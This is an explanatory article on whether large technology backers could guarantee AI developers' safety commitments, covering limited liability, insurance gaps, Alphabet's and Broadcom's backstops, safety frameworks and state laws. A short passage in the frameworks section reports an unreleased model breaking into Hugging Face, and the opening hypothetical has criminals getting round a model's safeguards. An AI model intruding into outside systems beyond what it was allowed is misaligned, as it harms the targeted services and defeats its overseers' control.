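# Could Big Tech Backers Guarantee AI Developers' Safety Commitments?

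## What is a guarantee, and why might an AI developer's safety promises need one?

A guarantee is a promise by one party to meet another's obligation if the other fails to. Lenders, landlords and regulators often ask a company's owner for one. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, to contain them and, in some circumstances, to stop work on them. Most of these promises are in safety frameworks, which set out the risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Developers may also owe money to people whom their models harm. Much richer companies own or fund several of these developers: Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. These backers could in principle guarantee the developers'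 safety obligations.

Suppose a developer releases a model, and criminals get round its safeguards and use it to disable payment systems in several countries. A court holds the developer liable for $400 billion, but the developer has only $100 billion. It pays out what it has and goes bankrupt, and the businesses and households harmed receive at most a quarter of what the court awarded. A technology company worth several trillion dollars owns 15 per cent of the developer and rents it the computers on which the model runs. That company writes off its stake but owes the victims nothing.

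### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

Limited liability protects the technology company. Under this rule, shareholders lose no more than they invested when their company cannot pay. The rule is useful because few people would buy shares in a business they do not run if they could lose their house over its debts. Courts sometimes disregard the rule or hold a shareholder liable for its own conduct, but victims cannot count on either.

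A bank or supplier that extends credit to a thinly funded subsidiary can charge more, take collateral, or ask the parent to guarantee the debt. The households in the example had no dealings with the developer before the attack, so they had no chance to bargain for protection. They would have a guarantee only if a legislature, a regulator, or the developer itself had arranged one beforehand.

*The Judgment Proof Problem*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1986), examines what happens when a company can cause more harm than it can pay for. Shavell calls a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay everything it owes, though lawyers sometimes reserve the term for people with no assets at all. By his definition, even a very rich company can be judgment proof if the harm is large enough. In his example, a party with $30,000 has the same reason to fear a $100,000 judgment as a $30,000 one, because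 it loses everything either way. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, even when it should not, because most of the possible loss would fall on others. Once the plant is built, the utility may also spend too little on safety.

Shavell also found that such a party has less reason to insure. If an owner with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses the owner would never have borne, so it can be rational to go without insurance.

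Shavell considered several remedies for firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, and all have drawbacks. The state can make insurance compulsory. It can also require a minimum level of assets, though Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, pointed out that this may shut out some poorer firms that ought to be allowed to operate. Regulators can set safety rules directly, if they know enough to write good ones. Or the law can extend liability to others who have some relationship with the party at fault. In Shavell's account, this reduces risk to the degree that those others have assets at stake and can control what that party does. A guarantee has much the same effect by contract. Whether it would make an AI developer more careful depends largely on how much control the guarantor has over the developer.

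### How a guarantee works

A guarantee involves three parties: the obligor, who owes the obligation; the guarantor, who is answerable if the obligor fails to meet it; and the beneficiary, who can enforce it. In the example, the developer would be the obligor and the technology company the guarantor. The beneficiary is harder to name because nobody knows in advance whom an AI accident will hurt, so a regulator or trustee would probably have to hold the right to enforce the guarantee on the victims' behalf. In the guarantees Google has already given for data centres that AI companies rent, the beneficiary is the landlord.

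A guarantee's value depends on its wording. Most guarantees cap the amount the guarantor can be made to pay. Some let the beneficiary go to the guarantor as soon as the obligor misses a payment, while others require the beneficiary to pursue the obligor first. In finance, a guarantee that pays only after the first payer defaults is often called a backstop. The guarantor normally has recourse, meaning a right to recover from the obligor what it has paid. Recourse is valuable when the obligor was merely late, but it would be worth very little against a bankrupt AI developer, and the guarantor would bear most of the loss.

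Several other instruments do similar work, and people confuse them with guarantees.

A surety bond is the instrument most similar to a guarantee. It also has three parties, but a bank or specialist surety company makes the promise. The issuer charges a fee, limits the promise to a fixed sum and usually wants collateral or a signed promise of repayment. A parent company gives a guarantee because it owns the obligor, and it often charges little or nothing.

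Insurance is an agreement between an insurer and its customer. The insurer pools premiums from many customers and does not expect a customer who has an accident to repay it. An injured outsider is usually not a party to the policy, and may get nothing from it if the insurer has a defence against its customer, such as an exclusion for that kind of loss.

An indemnity is a promise to compensate someone for a loss. Unlike a guarantor, a party that gives an indemnity generally remains liable even if the underlying debt turns out to be invalid. AI developers also give indemnities, commonly to customers worried about copyright claims, which add to what the developers may owe. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed indemnities with no cap.

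A comfort letter is the weakest of the group. In the 1980s the London bank Kleinwort Benson lent money to a metals-trading subsidiary of Malaysia Mining Corporation. The parent refused to guarantee the loan, but wrote that its policy was to ensure that the subsidiary could always meet its liabilities. The subsidiary failed after the tin market collapsed, and in 1989 the English Court of Appeal held that the parent owed the bank nothing, because it had stated its policy at the time and promised nothing about the future. Much of the language in AI developers' safety frameworks similarly describes present policy, which the developer can revise. This weakens any guarantee of a framework, because a guarantor ordinarily owes no more than the party it guarantees.

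Guarantees also differ in what the guarantor must do if the other party defaults. A payment guarantee requires it to pay money, while a performance guarantee requires it to see that the promised work is done, as when a parent company has to plug oil wells that its subsidiary abandoned. For an AI developer, a payment guarantee could cover damages or fines. A performance guarantee could cover completing safety tests or safeguarding a bankrupt developer's model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Whoever does this work needs the staff, the access and the legal right to step in. A performance guarantor that fails to act usually ends up paying for someone else to do the job, so the two kinds of guarantee can have similar results.

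For the worst harms, only a promise to act beforehand would be useful. Anthropic has told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Money paid afterwards could not remedy a disaster on that scale, so the case for payment guarantees is limited to large accidents that leave claimants, courts and a working economy behind.

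### Parents and strategic investors

Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, controls the developer's budget and leadership and takes all the profit, so if it guaranteed DeepMind's safety obligations, it would be promising something within its power. If a developer is only a division of its parent, with no separate legal existence, no guarantee is needed because the parent already owes the obligations itself.

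A strategic investor holds a minority stake in a developer and also trades with it, for example by selling it computing power. Such a stake can come with little control, as it does at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its stock-market listing, describes a class of non-voting shares, Class N, held mainly by strategic business partners. A partner with these shares cannot vote to delay a model, however much it has invested. Anthropic's founders control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board.

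If that partner guaranteed Anthropic's debts in full, it would bear all of the guaranteed loss from decisions other people make, but receive only a fraction of the gain. In exchange, it could ask for rights such as inspecting safety tests or vetoing a release. But every such right would shift power towards a company with a commercial interest in Anthropic's products, and Anthropic designed its structure so that financially disinterested trustees choose most of the board. An investor could also limit its guarantee to its own share of the company, which would be fairer to the investor but would again leave victims without full compensation. Under Shavell's condition, extending liability to a party with money but no control gets victims paid but does little directly to prevent the accident.

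### Why a high valuation does not settle the matter

The largest AI developers may seem too valuable to need a guarantee. Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion six months earlier (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*). Few court judgments would come near either valuation.

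But a valuation is the price of a company's shares, which belong to the shareholders, so the company cannot pay a claimant with it. The company can spend its cash, plus whatever it can borrow or raise by selling new shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. That was before the offering, which sold $81 billion of shares, though some of them may have come from existing holders, whose proceeds do not go to the company. A developer in this position could pay for a very serious accident. But Mowshowitz also put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Those payments fall due over time, and the computing power brings in revenue as long as the business is healthy. If the business failed, some of the commitments would turn into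 claims, and the suppliers would compete with the injured for the same cash.

The obvious way to turn a valuation into money is to sell new shares. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could raise $100 billion by issuing stock worth about 7 per cent of the company. But an accident that created a debt of that size would probably also drive customers away, bring in regulators and perhaps take the model responsible off the market, so the shares would fall just when the company needed to sell them. This is an example of wrong-way risk, the finance term for exposure that grows as the means of covering it shrink. The share price could also fall without an accident. Krudy quoted Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, who found the opening valuation "too rich for our tastes". An accident would hurt a backer's shares too, but Alphabet and Amazon have large advertising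 and retail businesses that do not depend on any one developer.

### How much insurance can developers buy?

Companies usually insure against debts they could not pay themselves, but AI developers have had difficulty getting that insurance. In an October Financial Times article, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, Criddle and Harris (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large lawsuits. Both had conventional business insurance but could not get cover for the full damages they might owe. According to Insurance Journal's (2025) summary of the article, OpenAI, working with the broker Aon, had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the matter put the figure significantly lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to about the amount agreed that it fell far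 short of the damages OpenAI might owe.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI was considering self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money, out of about $60 billion in investor funds, for future claims. A reserve may make payment quicker and more certain, but it doesn't increase the company's total assets. Backers already bear part of these losses, since the money came from them, but they can lose no more than they invested.

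Anthropic at the time owed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's AI insurance. It paid part of the settlement from its own resources, and Sellers reported a year later that insurance had not covered the full amount. Anthropic could afford this, but the settlement is still a fair measure of the insurance market, because copyright is a familiar kind of claim and the sum was modest compared with the potential cost of the accidents that worry safety researchers.

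The insurance market has since tightened. By late 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liability from their policies, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*. Such exclusions matter to developers even when the policies belong to other businesses, because a company that has lost its cover for AI mishaps has more reason to sue the firm that built the model. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Allen (2026) treated the withdrawal as established and proposed four policy measures to build a working market.

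The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's own disclosures of October 2026, in which the company warned that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a further warning that a single insurer, or the insurance industry as a whole, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident. Companies list remote dangers in IPO filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so the warning is not a forecast, but it is consistent with how insurers have been acting. Insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents to price the risk, as EconoFact explained, and because thousands of customers use the same model, one flaw could produce thousands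 of claims at once.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that developers insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. With their own money at risk, members would have reason to enforce standards and review each other's incidents. But the money would still come from AI companies, and a bad enough accident at one could scare customers and investors away from the others. A guarantee from Alphabet or Amazon would bring in money that those companies earn from other businesses.

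## Who stands behind the AI labs, and what do they already guarantee?

Backers' ties to AI developers range from outright ownership to non-voting shares. Some backers already guarantee developers' debts, mainly rent on data centres and loans for chips. These guarantees total tens of billions of dollars, and their terms are good evidence of what backers will agree to when a lender or landlord insists.

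### Who owns the labs

The table lists the main ties. The Anthropic figures are from its final prospectus of November 2026, which *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises. The OpenAI figures date from its restructuring in October 2025.

| Lab | Backer and stake | Money put in or committed | Who controls the lab | Stock-market status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
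| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, 100% | Alphabet's own budget | Alphabet | Alphabet trades on Nasdaq |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, about 27% | $13 billion | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board | Private at the restructuring |
| Anthropic | Amazon, 14.6% | About $18 billion | Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders | On Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Google, 13.4% | About $33 billion | As above | As above |
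| xAI | SpaceX, 100% | SpaceX's own budget | SpaceX | SpaceX shares traded publicly by June 2026 |

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had rejected DeepMind's request for a legal structure that would make it more independent. Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, the holding company it created in 2015. Businesses that use Gemini, the family of models DeepMind builds, generally contract with a Google company, so for many claims the debtor would already be one of the richest companies in the world. Google's businesses brought in all but about $0.8 billion of Alphabet's $229.7 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Alphabet's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). A guarantee from Alphabet would therefore add little to a debt that Google owes, though it would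 add a great deal if the debtor were a small subsidiary with few assets.

OpenAI's restructuring turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, then worth some $135 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, held about 26 per cent. The Foundation appoints the board and can remove directors, so Microsoft cannot choose who runs the company despite its slightly larger stake. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, held about 11 per cent by the end of 2025. Any shares OpenAI has sold since then will have reduced these percentages.

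Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of Anthropic, all in non-voting Class N shares. An earlier version of the prospectus projected slightly larger stakes of 14.7 per cent for Amazon and 13.7 per cent for Google, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The stakes shrank partly because Google had agreed to buy $10 billion of new shares, and that money bought fewer shares at the final price of $83 than at the $74 the earlier version assumed. Anthropic says a Class N share generally becomes an ordinary voting share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

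At the offer price, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. If Anthropic failed, the two companies would lose the value of those shares and whatever they had lent or guaranteed, but no more.

Contracts also limit the stakes that Google and Amazon may hold in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's stake cannot exceed 15 per cent. Amazon holds notes, a form of loan, which it may convert into shares only while its stake is at or below 12 per cent. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent. While the notes remain unconverted, Amazon is a lender as well as a shareholder, so if Anthropic went bankrupt, Amazon could claim repayment, possibly in competition with people Anthropic had harmed.

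In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, $10 billion at once and the rest as Anthropic reached certain milestones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that Google can tie the remaining $30 billion to revenue targets. A backer could likewise make later instalments depend on safety tests, without needing a vote or a guarantee.

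Amazon and Google also have leverage as Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses what it has bought. Sales through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Suppliers and distributors this large could press Anthropic to be careful, but they also earn more when Anthropic sells more, and they sell rival models. Anthropic has warned investors that it may be unable to foresee or manage all the conflicts these relationships create. Other backers are also suppliers. Nvidia and Microsoft committed $10 billion and $5 billion respectively in late 2025, and both bought more shares at the time of the listing, as did the chip companies AMD,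 Broadcom, Micron and TSMC.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. xAI's relationship to SpaceX is now roughly like DeepMind's to Alphabet. SpaceX called Grok one of its proprietary AI applications in the registration statement for its stock market listing, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029, though either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice.

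Alphabet also owns part of SpaceX, with shares worth $94.1 billion at 30 June 2026. On that date it held a further $124.3 billion of shares in private companies, mostly in one that it did not name but that is almost certainly Anthropic. Together these holdings made up nearly a quarter of Alphabet's $922 billion in reported assets, so a slump across the AI industry would reduce the assets behind an Alphabet guarantee.

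### Alphabet's data-centre backstops

A company that builds a data centre usually borrows most of the cost, and its lenders want to know that the tenant will keep paying rent until the loan is repaid. Many AI companies are too young to have a credit rating, so Alphabet has promised to cover the rent if the tenant stops paying. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) explains that the promise also helps Alphabet sell TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in competition with Nvidia's.

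As of 30 June 2026, Alphabet could have to pay at most $43.8 billion under these backstops, up from $16.9 billion six months earlier. The agreements had up to 15 years left, and the maximum shrinks as tenants pay their rent. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet may take over the lease and use the building itself or sublet it. Under certain conditions, or after a set period, it may also end a backstop by making a termination payment, part of which it may recover in cash or shares from the other parties.

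Suppose a tenant owes $100 million a year for 15 years and Alphabet guarantees all of it. Alphabet's maximum liability starts at $1.5 billion and falls to $1 billion after five years. If the tenant then fails, Alphabet must pay $100 million a year, but subletting the building for $80 million a year would reduce its loss to $20 million a year. If many AI companies are failing at the same time, Alphabet may not find a subtenant.

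These rights help explain why Alphabet carries the backstops as a liability of only $815 million, about 2 per cent of the maximum. It accounts for them as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether somebody else defaults. Its models for estimating that value include the likelihood of default and its own rights under the agreements. Most of the exposure is therefore missing from the balance sheet, as The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, pointed out, but Alphabet discloses the maximum in the notes to the same accounts.

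The estimate deserves more caution because few AI tenants have a long record of paying rent. The liability was $69 million at the end of 2025, or 0.4 per cent of the maximum at that date, so Alphabet's estimated cost per dollar guaranteed more than quadrupled in six months. Alphabet recorded only $77 million of the increase in the liability as a loss on its income statement. Most of the rest presumably came from newly signed agreements.

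Alphabet had signed $48.0 billion of backstops by 30 September, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). The total grew by $4.2 billion that quarter, compared with $26.8 billion in the first half of the year. But Alphabet had promised another $27.7 billion of backstops that it had not yet signed, including $10.0 billion for Crux AI, its computing venture with the investment firm Blackstone.

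Published totals for Alphabet's guarantees range from $6.5 billion to $98.5 billion, because they have different dates and count different things.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $6.5 billion | 30 September 2025 | Signed data-centre backstops |
| $16.9 billion | 31 December 2025 | Signed data-centre backstops |
| $43.8 billion (often rounded to $44 billion) | 30 June 2026 | Signed data-centre backstops |
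| $48.0 billion | 30 September 2026 | Signed data-centre backstops |
| $75.7 billion | 30 September 2026 | The $48.0 billion plus $27.7 billion promised but unsigned |
| $98.5 billion | 30 September 2026 | The $75.7 billion plus $22.8 billion of guarantees for power equipment |

The largest total, $22.8 billion, overstates what Alphabet does for AI developers because it helps other companies order equipment that Alphabet will need for its own future electricity supply. Alphabet does not name the data-centre tenants it covers, so the data-centre figures do not show how much protects any one lab.

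### Why the backed companies stay off Alphabet's books

Accounting rules require a company to consolidate entities it controls, which means reporting their assets and debts as its own. Alphabet does not consolidate the data-centre companies it backs, even though it could have to pay billions on their behalf.

Some of them are variable interest entities, an American accounting category for entities where voting shares are a poor guide to control, often because the entity has little capital of its own. A company must consolidate such an entity if it is the "primary beneficiary", which broadly means that it has power over the activities that most affect the entity's results and that it could receive significant gains or bear significant losses. A large guarantee may well satisfy the condition about losses. Alphabet says it does not consolidate these companies because it has determined that it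 does not direct the activities that most affect their economic performance.

Control also determines how Alphabet accounts for two other deals. It bought Intersect, a renewable-energy developer that is also a variable interest entity, for $5.9 billion in March 2026 and now consolidates it. It plans to transfer GFiber, its internet-service business, to a new company, and will own 49.99 per cent of that company and lend it $2.0 billion. Alphabet does not expect to consolidate the new company, because Alphabet will no longer be the primary beneficiary.

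A backer could probably guarantee some of a lab's debts on the same basis. If it also gained the power to decide which models the lab trains and releases, its accountants would have to consider whether to include the whole lab in its accounts.

### What Google gets for backing a lease

Google has taken payment for its guarantees in several forms. One of its earliest guarantees supported TeraWulf, a bitcoin-mining company that now builds data centres, at a 360-megawatt site in New York State. Morgan Stanley packaged that guarantee into a $3.2 billion construction bond. In return for the guarantee, Google received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, here a matter of pennies. The warrants covered about 14 per cent of TeraWulf, according to *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026).

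Quartz (2026) reported that Google agreed to back four of Anthropic's own leases at a project in Texas, as well as the contracts for power from a gas plant on the site. The project's lenders were providing a $14 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term debt. Google gave only the minimum support the lenders required and expected about 20 per cent of the project in exchange.

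A third project, in Hawesville, Kentucky, has the most detailed public terms. TeraWulf is building a 401-megawatt data centre for Anthropic on the site of an old aluminium smelter. *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* (Skibell, 2026) reported the 20-year lease in July 2026 and noted opposition to the site. Google's backstop followed in early November, when *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026) described it as a long-term guarantee.

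The $19 billion is the income TeraWulf expects from the lease over 20 years, not an amount that it has borrowed or that Google has set aside. 金融界's *谷歌为190亿美元AI数据中心租约提供信用支持，Anthropic算力支出激增77%* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, cautions against confusing it with financing. Lenders had reason to want Google's backing, because Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, while its spending on chips, power and infrastructure rose 77 per cent to $9.9 billion.

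Faisal, citing the Financial Times, reported the main terms in December. The backstop starts when the last data hall is running and ends once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade credit rating for three months. Both Anthropic and TeraWulf pay Google for it. TeraWulf expects to finish building in early 2028 and expects Anthropic to qualify in the same year. If both dates hold, Google will guarantee less than a year of rent, which averages about $950 million annually. But Blackstone has told investors that Anthropic may not earn an investment-grade rating straight after its listing, and a delay would keep Google liable for longer. Until the last hall is running, buyers of TeraWulf's planned $5 billion of bonds will have no protection from Google.

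A credit rating would be a poor trigger for ending a safety guarantee. It is a reasonable test of whether a tenant can pay its rent, but a company with an excellent rating can still be unable to pay the damages a court could award against it.

### Broadcom's cover for Anthropic's chips

Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google, has guaranteed debt used to buy the chips themselves. Anthropic had no credit rating and could not borrow enough to buy them, and neither Google nor Broadcom wanted to keep them on its own books. So Morgan Stanley helped set up a separate company that borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors. If the payments stop, Broadcom's guarantee covers most of the debt, and Broadcom can take over the lease.

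Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, describes how the vehicle divides its $34.5 billion of debt into tranches whose lenders have different rights.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Investors in the A2 tranche accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than those in B, which is worth $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's guarantee explains only part of that gap, because B investors are also repaid after A1 and A2 if the vehicle loses money, and they would have charged extra for that even without the guarantee. While lenders were still discussing the terms, Semafor reported a wider gap, with rates of 4.75 to 5 per cent on the covered debt and 8.75 to 9 per cent on the rest.

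Other loans suggest Anthropic has had to pay about 9 per cent when it borrows on its own credit. Rijo reported that $42 billion of Broadcom notes, a separate arrangement that finances Anthropic's chip rent, carry 9 per cent interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. For data centres, The Decoder gave a median rate of 7.1 per cent on projects backed by Google and 9.3 per cent for cloud companies that rely on Nvidia chips. Those projects differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of the value of Google's backing.

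Accounts of Broadcom's exposure differ slightly. Epoch AI put the covered debt at $30 billion out of $34.5 billion, The Decoder at about $30 billion of a $35 billion purchase, and Semafor at $31 billion, with another $4.6 billion uncovered. The financial newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, cites Broadcom's quarterly report from June, which gives a maximum of $29 billion. Broadcom's figure is the best guide to its legal limit, since the press figures came from people familiar with the deal. The $42 billion of notes should not be added to these totals, because the notes are loans, while the backstop is a promise to cover loans made by others.

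Semafor also noted that guarantors can fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA guaranteed more than $1 trillion of debt. When losses mounted, rating agencies downgraded the insurers and every bond they had insured. Google and Broadcom have far larger businesses outside guarantees, but both have concentrated their guarantees in one young industry. A slump that stopped one AI company from paying its rent would probably hurt others too.

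### Indemnities for customers

Cloud companies also promise to protect their customers against some legal claims, and at least one backer has done this for a lab's models. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any damages. Two months later it extended the promise to businesses that use OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service. To be covered, customers must keep the content filters on and follow the other precautions Microsoft specifies. Google made a similar promise for its own generative AI products in October 2023, covering claims over both its models' training data and their output.

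These promises can be open-ended. Alphabet indemnifies Google Cloud customers, advertisers, landlords and others against losses from intellectual-property claims, breaches of contract and some other causes. Several of the agreements limit the amount of a claim or the time for making one, but Alphabet reported that it cannot reasonably estimate the maximum it might have to pay under all of them because the facts of each differ. Its payments so far have not materially affected its finances, but it said future payments could be significant. At 30 June 2026, it knew of no material claim that was probable or reasonably possible.

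Big technology companies are therefore willing to accept some liabilities without a known maximum. They have done so for familiar kinds of claim that have led to small payments in the past, and where the promise helps to win customers. An indemnity also pays only the customer. In the example of criminals who use a model to disable payment systems, a bank that bought the model might have some protection, but a household whose savings were frozen could not claim under the bank's contract.

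### Guarantees of safety promises

None of the guarantees described above covers a lab's safety obligations. Google has backed Anthropic's rent and power contracts, and Broadcom has backed Anthropic's chip debt. The guarantees and indemnities in Alphabet's June accounts concern data centres, power equipment and claims against its business partners. No backer promises in these agreements to compensate the public for harm caused by a lab's model, to finish a lab's safety tests, or to make sure that the lab stops work when its safety framework requires it.

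A backer could have made such a promise privately, since companies do not have to publish every contract. But injured people would struggle to enforce an agreement they had never heard of. Without a guarantee, anyone who wants a backer to pay must show that the backer itself did something wrong. Families have tried to do this by suing Google over the chatbots of Character.AI, a start-up whose technology Google licensed. Anthropic's landlords and lenders, by contrast, could bargain for protection in advance. Rent is also easier to guarantee than safety, because it is a known sum and the guarantor can take over the building.

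## Which safety obligations could a backer guarantee?

A guarantee is worth having only if somebody can enforce the underlying obligation. Google and Broadcom could guarantee Anthropic's rent and chip debt because a landlord or lender could already sue under a contract. Safety obligations are more varied. They include promises in a developer's published safety framework, statutory duties, debts to people whom a model has harmed, and the cost of particular tasks, such as shutting a model down or protecting its weights from theft.

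### Promises in safety frameworks

Developers reserve the right to change their frameworks. OpenAI calls its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) "a living document" that "will be updated". An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews changes, OpenAI's leadership decides on them, and the board can reverse the decision. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It would have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

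Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) has a similar clause: "We will continually update the RSP". The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in its fourth version, warns, "We may change our approach over time as we gain experience".

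Some of these revisions have changed the main promise. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Even if that is right, a backer that had guaranteed the policy in 2025 would have ended up guaranteeing a weaker promise.

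OpenAI is also rewriting its framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company decided to do so because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and a second model, Astra, appeared to have reached the framework's highest danger level for hacking.

It is hard to see who could sue if a developer broke one of these promises. A contract claim needs an agreement, and a company that posts a policy on its website has not ordinarily made an agreement with everyone who reads it. Some people have partial remedies:

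- A customer could write the framework into its own contract and sue for its own losses.
- Shareholders in a listed developer could sue if false statements about safety had inflated the share price.
- The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive consumers.
- An injured person could use the framework in a negligence case, as evidence of the precautions that the developer itself thought sensible.

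None of them could make a developer run a test that it had openly dropped from its policy.

Even if the framework didn't change, a breach would be hard to prove because the developer usually judges its own compliance. At Google DeepMind, a release goes ahead once "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticised this reliance on internal judgment and found the governance section thin. A guarantor could answer almost any claim by pointing to the developer's finding that it had complied.

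Regulators with bargaining power have obtained firmer terms. Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the board's safety committee could halt a model's release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. A backer could guarantee a promise like this more easily because its wording is definite and an official can insist that the company keep it.

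### Duties under statute

Three laws now impose safety duties on developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Who is responsible | Main duties | Largest fine | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties need group revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; report on new models; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
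| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, with a similar revenue test | Publish safety protocols; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed December 2025 and since amended; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | The "provider", which develops a model or has one developed and markets it under its own name | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep models secure | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began August 2025; the Commission could impose fines from August 2026 |

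The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) comes closest to making the promises in developers' safety frameworks enforceable. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. But the developer can still weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

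Developers also choose which document the law applies to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its official framework under SB 53. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework, which can go beyond the law, as a separate document. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The Preparedness Framework contains OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. California's attorney general would find that promise harder to enforce than one in the official document. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

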